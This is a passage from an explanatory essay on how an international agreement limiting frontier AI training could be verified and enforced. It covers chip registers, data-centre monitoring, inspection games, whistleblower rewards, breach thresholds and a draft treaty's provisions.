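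If a register reliably covers all new chips, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. An agreement could also try to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training runs on monitored clusters for new methods, and that software scan people's requests to AI models for signs of restricted research. This would require reading a great deal of other people's work and would miss research on unmonitored machines.

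### Looking inside known data centres

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show that none are removed, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

AI training and other computing work leave different patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when nobody was trying to fool them. It is unknown how accurate they would be with an uncooperative operator, and no published study reports how often power data alone would produce false alarms.

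When violations are rare, even a classifier that is 95% accurate will mostly flag compliant sites. Suppose an agreement bans training at 1,000 data centres and one of them breaks the ban. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it will flag about 50 compliant sites and probably the one breaking the ban, so each flagged site has about a 2% chance of being in violation. That is useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but it is far below the 79% confidence that a government in Gan's game needs before it restarts a race.

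Network taps give better evidence. They record a sample of the data passing between machines, which the verifier compares with what the declared work should have produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Amodo, a hardware company, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of chips, and that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded team is trying to break. Expanding from one rack to every large data centre would be a big step. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could take millions of devices, and the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

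A verifier can also re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a secure cluster, check that the results match, and add up the chip time. If the declared jobs take up all the available time, none is left for a secret job.

The weakness of accounting for chip time is the margin of error. If a verifier can account for 95% of chip time in a data centre with 10,000 chips, the missing 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running constantly, which may not matter. Across a million declared chips, it is equivalent to 50,000, several times as many as in a hidden site that satellites would probably find.

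A verifier needs good records to re-run a developer's work. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at intervals and records which data it used in between. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks whether the resulting weights are nearly the same. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, claiming that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing weights or data. That is true for small computations, but Ansari reports that these zero-knowledge proofs are still too inefficient for a frontier training run and that more practical protocols need research. Both kinds of proof can show how a developer made a declared model, but they can't rule out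 that the developer made another one.

Test results also need to be authenticated, because a safety test means little if the model that passed isn't the model in use. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing can help. The chip runs only a program both sides have approved, keeps the contents secret from both, and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But the security isn't yet good enough for rival states. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024. Authenticating a result also doesn't show that the test was a good one.

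### Asking people

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might disclose a violation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Interviews could also reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts.

Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 25% if 287 people know and 71% if 1,254 know. If AI agents did most of the research and 30 people supervised them, the chance would be 3%. Nobody knows the real odds, and people on a secret project would be fewer and more loyal than average, so these numbers only illustrate how much the chance of a report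 depends on the size of the group.

National intelligence agencies can monitor the other side without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from these agencies. But their evidence is hard to show to anyone else, and it can be badly wrong. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, US agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They based this almost entirely on presumption, and Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

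### Adding the layers up

No single method checks all four claims well, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check all four claims, so if one fails, the others serve as backup.

Suppose four independent layers of monitoring each have a 30% chance of detecting a breach in time and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest party. The chance that all four miss a breach is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so together they detect about 76% of breaches in time. The chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

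Deterrence requires (y − x)F > g. With one layer of monitoring, the penalty F must be about 3.6 times the gain from cheating, g. With four layers, it need only be about 1.5 times the gain, which helps when the cheater is a superpower that nobody can punish heavily.

More frequent alarms are also weaker evidence. If a government initially estimates a 5% chance of a violation, an alarm from at least one layer raises that estimate to only about 34%. If it instead waits until at least two layers agree, the detection rate falls to 35%, but the false alarm rate falls to about 0.2%, and an alarm raises the estimate to 89%. This meets both of Gan's thresholds, a 32% detection rate and 79% confidence, using four methods that are each rather poor.

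These results depend heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose half of all possible breaches are invisible to every layer. A layer that detects 30% of all breaches must then catch 60% of the visible half, and the four layers together detect 49% of breaches instead of 76%. Even 49% is too high, because it is calculated for breaches that occur at random, and a party that knows about the blind spot will use it to avoid detection entirely.

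False alarms can be correlated too. Suppose half of each layer's 2% false-alarm rate comes from a shared cause, such as an unusual but legal workload that sets off all four. Two alarms are then much weaker evidence, raising the suspicion from 5% to only about 63%.

Some layers of verification share the same weaknesses. Network taps, power meters and re-run training cover only declared data centres, so adding more of them does not help find hidden ones. Whistleblowers, interviews and much of human intelligence depend on the same workforce, so automation would weaken them all at once. Baker and colleagues point out that layers can also reinforce each other, since tampering with chips or meters takes accomplices, each of whom might talk. Still, an agreement with six layers may have only two or three that are independent for the breach that matters most.

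### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, told Fox News in September 2026 that it would be impossible to check whether China honoured a commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Current equipment limits what can be monitored. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification, but they wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres. An agreement that had to start next year couldn't use these meters.

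Verification may be possible for large data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Inspectors with physical access to the machines can also settle many questions that would otherwise need a tamper-proof chip nobody has built, and Scher and Thiergart base much of their optimism on this. A lot therefore depends on whether rival governments would let inspectors in.

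*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating can't fully explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. It might still refuse, because the inspectors would learn about more than its compliance.

In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The watcher notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded with probability τ. The agreement is worth S to the two states together, because it spares them an arms race, and the watcher can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the first state would be if it were newly armed than if it were caught and punished, and δ is the discount factor. The first state complies if

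δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the actor's expected loss, since the reward ends if the watcher notices the attempt or the new weapon appears. The right side is its expected gain. A weapon that is quick to build makes λ large and a very decisive one makes G large, so either requires a larger τ. A secret AI breakout might be both quick and decisive.

If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some level of monitoring short of perfection would always be enough, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result is more optimistic than Gan's, partly because monitoring in this model costs no money. But real inspectors also see bases, weaknesses and targets, and past some level of openness the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the minimum openness needed to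 reassure the monitoring state is no higher than the maximum that is safe for the monitored state.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The limits that worked best covered big warships, which spies could count without inspections. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the obstruction made it look guilty. Inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes for good, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the war in 2003.

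AI looks like a bad case for cooperation without a perfect enforcer. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost never emerged where a technology was widely used and its military and civilian versions looked alike. They place drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons in this "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there too. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

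Their prediction is most convincing for military software, where the difference between a weapon and a civilian product may lie in the code. But a limit on large training runs applies equally to civilian and military projects, so the verifier doesn't have to tell them apart. Disclosure remains a serious problem, because an AI data centre may hold model weights, trade secrets, customers' data and government work. Inspections that leaked the leader's ideas would also shorten the response window.

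### Checking without seeing everything

Earlier agreements protected secrets by limiting inspectors' access. Inspectors under the Korean armistice could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where inspectors could go and for how long. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors count chips and seal cables without using the computers.

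Computing also offers an option that arms inspectors never had, because a computer can check secret data and output only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the verifier supplies and guards the computers inside a secure room, while the inspected party controls the space around the room and checks everything that leaves it. The computers process the weights and training data and output only "pass" or "fail". A thousand such answers amount to 125 bytes, which is far too little to leak the weights of a large model, since those can take up a terabyte.

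Both sides then have to trust the equipment, since a tap or a sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties use simple, open designs, vet them together, and take random samples apart. The two countries could start on this engineering problem before they agree on any limits, and Shih and colleagues discuss how to do such research in a way both would trust. It is less clear whether verification tools would change any government's mind. In nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, verification researchers agreed that the lack of such tools contributes a good deal to the belief that an arms race is inevitable, but they did not agree on how much having them would affect decisions.

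All of these protections work best in declared data centres. To check a suspicion that chips are hidden on a military base, someone has to go to the base, or very close to it, and no secure room can limit what they see on the way. Transparency and security therefore conflict most in the search for hidden data centres, which is also the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

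## How to inspect with few inspectors and keep them honest

Inspectors can't be in every declared data centre at once, let alone search every military base for hidden ones. They have to choose where to go and when, and a party that wants to cheat will try to guess their choices. Game theorists began studying this problem for arms control in the 1960s and call it an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes it from quality control, where faults are accidents and nobody is trying to hide them.

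### Guessing and being guessed

Suppose a party gains 1 from a breach that nobody sees and loses 2 from one that the inspector catches. A visit costs the inspector 0.1 and always uncovers a breach in time to stop the harm. An unseen breach costs the inspector 1. The payoffs are, with the party's first:

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Party complies** | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |
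| **Party breaches** | −2, −0.1 | 1, −1 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the inspector always visits, the party complies, so the visits waste money. If the inspector never visits, the party breaches, so the inspector wants to resume. The only equilibrium is for both to act at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent. The party is indifferent when the inspector visits one time in three, because the expected gain from breaching without a visit (2/3 × 1) then equals the expected loss from breaching with one (1/3 × 2). The inspector is indifferent when the party breaches one time in ten, because the expected harm of 0.1 then equals the cost of a visit.

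A heavier penalty has a surprising effect in this game:

| Party's loss if caught | Inspection rate | Breach rate | Breaches that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |

A heavier penalty doesn't change the breach rate, which depends only on the cost of a visit and how much the inspector loses from an unseen breach. The inspector responds to the heavier penalty by visiting less, so more breaches succeed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for games of this kind and showed that rewards for good behaviour don't change the breach rate either. If the party received 0.5 for complying, the inspector would halve the visits and the party would still breach one time in ten. Making visits cheaper does lower the breach rate, to 2% if each visit costs 0.02.

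The herders' authority could make up for poor detection with a larger fine because its detection rate was fixed. An inspector who can choose how often to inspect will respond to a larger fine by inspecting less, which undoes some or all of the fine's benefit.

People don't follow the theory exactly. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), Rauhut and Junker had 196 participants play a version of the game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. The theory predicted that raising the punishment from 6 points to 25 would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. Both fell, and theft fell more than inspections did. The inspectors cut back less than predicted, so the thieves had more to fear. Governments with analysts and years to study each other might follow the theory more closely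 than students who played 30 rounds, but penalties probably still deter some violations.

### Announcing the odds

The inspector does much better if it makes a binding announcement that it will visit at random 34% of the time. A breach then earns the party 0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 2 = −0.02 on average, so the party complies every time. The inspector's average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.034, and the party is no worse off than before. *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), calls this inspector leadership.

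Commitment also makes penalties useful again. If being caught costs the party 9, an announced rate just above 10% deters every breach.

Tsebelis argued that a higher inspection rate can't last, because the police will want to relax once everybody complies. That is true if the inspector can quietly change the rate. An inspector at 34% pays for many visits that find nothing, and could save money by skipping the next one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) therefore has the inspector use a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify.

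An international inspectorate would also need funding that member governments can't withdraw after a long run of clean reports. Such a run can mean that inspections are working, but it also gives governments an obvious excuse to cut the budget. Several years' funding paid in advance would help.

The inspection budget also needs slack. Suppose inspectors have four visits for 12 months, and the party can count them. In von Stengel's model, the party complies as long as any visits remain and cheats once they run out. With the penalties used here, his formulas give a 25% chance that the visits run out before the year ends, even on the best random schedule. If the inspectors instead draw lots afresh each month, with a one in three chance of a visit, the party never knows that it is safe from inspection. They would need more than four visits in 37% of years, but seven would be enough in 98% of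 all years.

Inspectors must also be able to visit any site that is drawn, at short notice. A host that can delay a visit by a week can remove evidence first. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead. Drawing sites also requires a list of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, would create one by gathering AI chips into declared facilities. Undeclared sites wouldn't be on the list, so inspectors would have to search for them based on suspicion.

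Finally, neither side should be able to rig or predict the draw that selects the site to inspect. For example, each party could submit a sealed number, and the sum of the numbers could determine the site.

The number of visits looks manageable if breaches take a long time. A party planning a secret six-month training run cares about the chance of a visit at any time during the run. To raise that chance above one third, inspectors need to visit each site with a probability of only about 6.5% a month, which means 65 visits a month for 1,000 data centres, or six or seven for the 100 largest. Under START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years. The proposal for an "IAEA for AI" would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and could narrow them further to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone had tampered with the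 remote monitoring.

All these rates are correct only if inspectors never miss a breach when they visit. If they detect only 60% of breaches, the announced rate in the monthly game has to rise from one third to 56%. If they detect less than a third, even constant visits won't deter breaches.

### Giving inspectors a reason to look

Announcing an inspection rate achieves little if the inspectors turn up and don't look. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a way to pay people for effort that nobody else can see.

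In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob will report one every night without counting. If she pays for clean reports, he will always report that the till is fine. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

Ann solves this by secretly taking some money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

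Suppose an inspection takes effort that the inspector values at 1, and head office plants a violation in 5% of the sites. Head office pays 20 for reporting a planted violation and about 1.05 for a correct clean report. An inspector who does the work earns 2 on average, which leaves 1 after the effort. An inspector who skips the inspection and always reports a clean site also gets 1 on average, as does one who always reports a violation, so slightly higher payments make honest work the best choice. The payment for reporting a planted violation has to rise as planted violations become rarer, to 100 if they are in only 1% of sites.

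Agencies already test inspectors in a similar way. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to airport X-ray screens, and government auditors have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the guards.

Rahman sets out several conditions for the scheme to work. The inspector mustn't know which sites contain a test. Whoever pays must be bound to pay, and there must be a record of what they planted that they can't alter. Otherwise, they could save money by denying a correct report. The payments may have to be very large. The inspector also mustn't collude with anyone who knows about the test, and Rahman calls vulnerability to such collusion a notable weakness of his contracts.

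Another difficulty is that Bob gets nothing for reporting a real theft, since Ann took no money that night. He will still report it if he can't tell it from one of Ann's. An AI inspector who could tell the difference would lose pay by reporting a real breach, so planted violations have to look real. The inspectorate should also pay for reports of real violations once it has confirmed them.

In a data centre, a test could be an unregistered rack or an undeclared job planted for the inspector to find. The host would have to help set it up, and could tip off the inspector or pass off a real breach as a test. Depositing a sealed description of the test with a third party beforehand would guard against the false excuse but not the tip-off. Tests on the monitoring data are safer because the host need not know about them. Head office could insert traces of a fictitious training run into the records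 that analysts review, like the images of bombs on the X-ray screen.

These tests would also measure the inspectors' detection rate, which was a guess in the previous estimates of detection. If inspectors find 18 of 30 well-disguised violations, their detection rate is probably between 42% and 75%. Even this rough range is enough to tell whether the announced inspection rate is high enough, at least for the kinds of breach that head office thought to plant.

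Bribery is harder to deal with. Adding a supervisor for each inspector, and a supervisor for the supervisor, doesn't solve it. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) found that such a chain can't keep monitors honest if they care only about money, neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals with each other, and rewards and punishments are limited. Inspectors with some professional pride would do better, but a superpower hiding a decisive project could offer them more than any inspectorate could pay.

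Unlike restaurants, rival countries can supply inspectors to check each other. An American on a team inspecting a Chinese data centre has little reason to cover up a breach but might exaggerate one, so the team would also need members from countries with less at stake.

### Rewarding people who already know

Employees on a secret project can report it without having to search for it. Suppose rewards and protection raised each person's chance of reporting it in a given year from one in a thousand to five in a thousand. The chance of at least one report that year would rise from 25% to 76% on a project of 287 people, but only from 3% to 14% on a project of 30.

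The best-known model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting fines. It paid out $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, credits the programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. The bill it describes would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. The US Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. An earlier case shows what the authorities miss without informants. According to Lawfare, TSMC did not tell them that its factories had apparently made chips for the Chinese company Huawei until an outside research firm had noticed, and by then millions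 of chips had reached China.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suggests that an international whistleblower programme could deter states from breaking an agreement by making violations more likely to be discovered. American programmes fund rewards from fines, but nobody can collect a fine from a superpower, so the parties would have to pay into a reward fund at the start. An employee who exposes a government's secret project will also need somewhere safe to live, so Scher and Thiergart include guarantees of asylum.

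Large rewards attract false reports as well as true ones. The fund can discourage false reports by paying only when an inspection confirms the tip, but someone still has to decide which tips justify one of the few available inspections.

Acting on a tip can also expose the person who sent it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a wrongdoer who threatens to retaliate against an informant and watches the authorities for signs of a tip. The more closely the authorities' actions follow the tips, the easier it is to intimidate informants. Random inspections help hide tips. If inspectors came only after tips, every visit would reveal one. If they also visit each site at random with a 6.5% probability each month, and tips arrive in 1% of months, only about 13% of visits follow a tip.

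### Deciding what counts as a breach

Much of the evidence will be ambiguous. Avenhaus and Krieger treat the decision whether to sound an alarm as a statistical test, in which the inspectorate can raise a false alarm or miss a violation.

Suppose inspectors reduce their evidence to a score. It averages 0 at compliant sites and 2 at sites in breach, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. They declare a breach whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The last column assumes that a government put the chance of a breach at 5% beforehand:

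| Threshold | Breaches detected | False alarms | Penalty needed, relative to the gain | Chance that a declared breach is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.1 | 54% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 6.4 | 86% |

Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more real breaches. A threshold of 1 needs the smallest penalty to deter breaches, but almost four in five of the breaches declared would be false. A threshold of 3 gives fairly reliable verdicts, but the penalty has to be more than six times the gain from a breach. No threshold on this score meets both of Gan's conditions, a 32% chance of detection and 79% confidence. With detection at 32%, confidence reaches only about 71%.

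A second inspection can improve accuracy in a way that moving the threshold can't. Suppose a score above 1 leads only to a fresh inspection, and the inspectors declare a breach only if that inspection scores above 2. They then detect 42% of breaches, wrongly accuse 0.4% of compliant sites, and are right about 86% of the time when they declare a breach. This works only if the second inspection draws on separate evidence and comes soon enough to be useful. Inspectors also have to revisit 16% of compliant sites, but those sites will resent another visit much less than an accusation. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that announcing the procedure in advance can still secure compliance when false alarms are possible, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

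The parties should fix the threshold for non-compliance before any case arises, because afterwards the accused will want it higher and the accuser will want it lower. They also have to agree on who applies it. At the IAEA, inspectors report what they found, and a board of member states decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. If the United States and China each had a veto on such a board, it would never find either of them non-compliant, and neither country would accept a board that the other controlled.

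A more realistic arrangement is a panel of technical experts, mostly from other countries, that decides only whether the evidence passes the agreed threshold and publishes its reasons. Each government would decide for itself how to respond, but the panel's findings would give both sides a public signal to act on. Governments may not want to show the panel their secret intelligence, so some of the best evidence might never reach it. The panel can be tested the same way as the inspectors, by adding files from planted violations and from sites known to be clean to its real cases.

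## Getting powerful actors to join and answering a breach

After a panel finds a breach, someone still has to respond to it. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in the early days of arms control, when most of the debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. His RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the problem a year later in an article titled "After Detection, What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts 2001) quotes his warning that even near-certain detection won't stop a government that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

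### Restoring the balance or punishing the cheat

Iklé distinguished between restorative and punitive military responses to a treaty violation. In a restorative response, the injured country returns to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming the tests it had given up. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty. Iklé expected restoration alone to deter little, because a country could gain by cheating undetected and would be no worse off than before if caught.

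That is a little too pessimistic, because the cheat also loses whatever the treaty was worth to it. The restart in Gan's game is purely restorative, yet it deters a breach because each country values the pause at 2.5 and the open race at only 1.0. But a government that signed mainly to make its rival stop may value the pause much less. With a successful breakout still worth 3.2, the detection rate has to reach these levels:

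| What honest pausing is worth to the country | Detection rate needed if the rival only restarts | Detection rate needed if the response leaves the cheat with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 32% | 22% |
| 2.0 | 55% | 38% |
| 1.1 | 95% | 66% |

If the only threat is a return to racing, inspectors have to be nearly perfect to deter a reluctant signatory. A harsher response would help, but it demands more of the injured country. Iklé wrote that this country must be ready to make a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. After a breach, it may prefer to avoid both. His best answer was that a breach shows what the violator intends, which gives the injured country its own reasons to arm. A threat to punish is more credible when the punishment also protects the country that carries it out.

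Iklé had less faith in other penalties. He thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short". He expected economic and political sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that governments would maintain sanctions that interfered with policies that seemed more important.

### Leaving it to somebody else

Punishing a country usually hurts the punishers too. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties that no third party can enforce, points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that larger breaches take heavier penalties to deter, and that threats of heavier penalties are less credible because carrying them out would hurt the punishers more.

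When a breach injures several countries, each would prefer that another respond. Suppose a response by any one country benefits every injured country by 2, but the country that responds loses 1 by doing so. A single injured country would respond, for a net gain of 1. Two might each hold back and hope that the other acts. If both choose at random, with odds that leave each indifferent between responding and holding back, there is a 25% chance that neither responds. With six injured countries, the chance that nobody responds is 44%.

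Countries have mostly cared about breaches near them. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Reluctant governments can also question the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons, and Roberts thought this made later American accusations harder to believe. He also thought some governments must find arguing about evidence more convenient than imposing penalties. An independent panel to assess the evidence would weaken that excuse.

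If China broke an AI agreement, the United States would have no one else to leave the punishment to, and China would be in the same position if the United States broke it. That removes the free-rider problem between them, but each would bear the whole burden of punishing the other.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

A country can also avoid punishment by never joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that countries join and keep only if they benefit from doing so. In one model, countries choose whether to sign. In another, they cooperate repeatedly but can renegotiate after a breach. In both models, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource.

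A simplified example shows why. Suppose each of ten countries could restrain its AI companies. A country that did so would lose 5 units, but each of the ten, including itself, would gain 2. If all ten did so, each would gain 20 and lose 5, for a net gain of 15. But a country acting alone would lose 5 and gain only 2, so none restrains its companies. Now suppose some of them sign a treaty under which members restrain their companies whenever doing so benefits them as a group.

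Three members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, because each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one of them left, the other two would abandon restraint as well, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 1, so all three stay. The seven outsiders get 6 each without restraining themselves. An outsider that joined would get only 8 − 5 = 3, so none of them joins. The ten countries together gain 45, out of a possible 150.

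The alternative is to include everybody and ask for less. Under a full-strength treaty of ten countries, one that drops out saves 5 and loses the 2 it got from its own restraint, for a net gain of 3. Suppose the heaviest penalty the others would actually impose costs it 1. That is too little to keep it in the full treaty, but just enough to keep it in a treaty that asks for a third as much restraint, where leaving gains it only 1. Each country then gets 5, for a total of 50. Barrett calls the choice "narrow but deep" versus "broad but shallow", and favours the latter for problems such as climate change, where the total cost of action falls as more countries take part.

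A good record of compliance can therefore be misleading, since countries may have promised only what they would have done anyway.

Penalties for outsiders can change the result. Suppose each member of the deep treaty stops some of its trade with non-members, so that every outsider loses 1 for each member. A country still gains 3 by staying out, but once there are more than three other members, it loses more than that in trade. From then on, every outsider wants to join. It is hard to get the first few members to sign and to make sure they would really restrict trade.

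Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, threatened to restrict trade with non-members in this way. Barrett thinks the threat was credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, so restricting trade protected the members' own industries. An AI agreement could give its members the same commercial motive to deny chips to outsiders, because customers and engineers would move to the outsiders if only the members slowed down.

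But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. He recommended breaking the climate problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases. A similar approach might work for AI, with one agreement on counting chips and another on reporting incidents, for example, so that a dispute over one wouldn't have to end both.

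Barrett's most pessimistic result is about agreements with many parties, and only two countries lead in AI. He found that two patient players can sustain full cooperation even when they can renegotiate, while three or more may not be able to. However, a third country might catch up with two that have stopped advancing, so a treaty between the leaders will eventually have to deal with outsiders.

### A long future makes the terms harder to settle

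Every calculation in the repeated games so far favoured patient players, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that patience also has a drawback. In his account, states first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they chose. If they expect the agreement to last, they have more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain by holding out for better terms.

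Suppose the two herders agree that they should limit their grazing but not on how to split their joint profit of 20 a season. One of them could settle now for 9 a season, or refuse and eventually get 11. Neither earns anything while they argue. If the discount factor δ is 0.5, that herder would lose more by waiting even one season than the larger share would add. If δ is 0.9, it is worth holding out for one season, and if δ is 0.99, for as many as 19. Neither knows how long the other can wait, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Two very patient herders could both hold out for many seasons before starting to cooperate.

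Fearon suggested that this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the usual theory that cooperation fails mostly because of the fear of cheating. It also fits AI well. Hardly anyone would fight over the exact terms of a three-month pause, but an agreement meant to last for decades might settle which country stays ahead. Both sides therefore have good reason to bargain hard, and their companies keep building in the meantime. A shorter agreement with scheduled renewals would lower the stakes of the first negotiation, though it would also give each side less to lose by cheating near the end.

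### A coalition that controls the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China as members. Other countries would join partly for security and for access to AI infrastructure. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and the coalition could impose sanctions on countries that stayed out.

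In Barrett's terms, this is a deep treaty that two countries could start, because their control of the chip supply lets them impose heavy losses on countries that stay out. The two countries would bear losses too. The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and inspections might leak sensitive information. Against a small country with no chip industry, the threat to cut off supplies is believable, and carrying it out would do the two countries little harm. After a false alarm, the small country would lose some of its computing until an inspection cleared it.

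The draft works much less well between its two founders, China and the United States. The council acts by consensus, so either country could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory or an official finding that it broke the treaty. Inspectors would need the approval of both the accuser and the accused, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The accused would have only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, but these short deadlines don't help if it can block the next step.

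The institute proposes that the two powers rely on themselves. Each would run its own verification and receive everything the treaty's technical staff collected. If one found credible evidence that the other was building superintelligence, the draft would allow it to respond directly, including by sabotage and military strikes.

Under the draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, so that it could not start training AI models as soon as it left. A superpower seems unlikely to dismantle its data centres before leaving. The draft's own commentary cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

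The institute agrees with critics that neither government has the political will to sign today, but it expects leaders who understood the danger to act. It sketches stages that begin with smaller steps, such as a promise not to use AI first in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Critics might also object that a country that cheated could break out quickly if its chips still existed. The institute replies that destroying the chips and the factories might stretch a breakout to a decade or more, but would also sacrifice safe uses of AI. It hopes that strong verification and willingness to enforce the treaty will be enough. Some may fear that the monitoring would help authoritarian governments, but the institute sees a greater danger in a race that leaves a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

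### Limiting trade to bring China in

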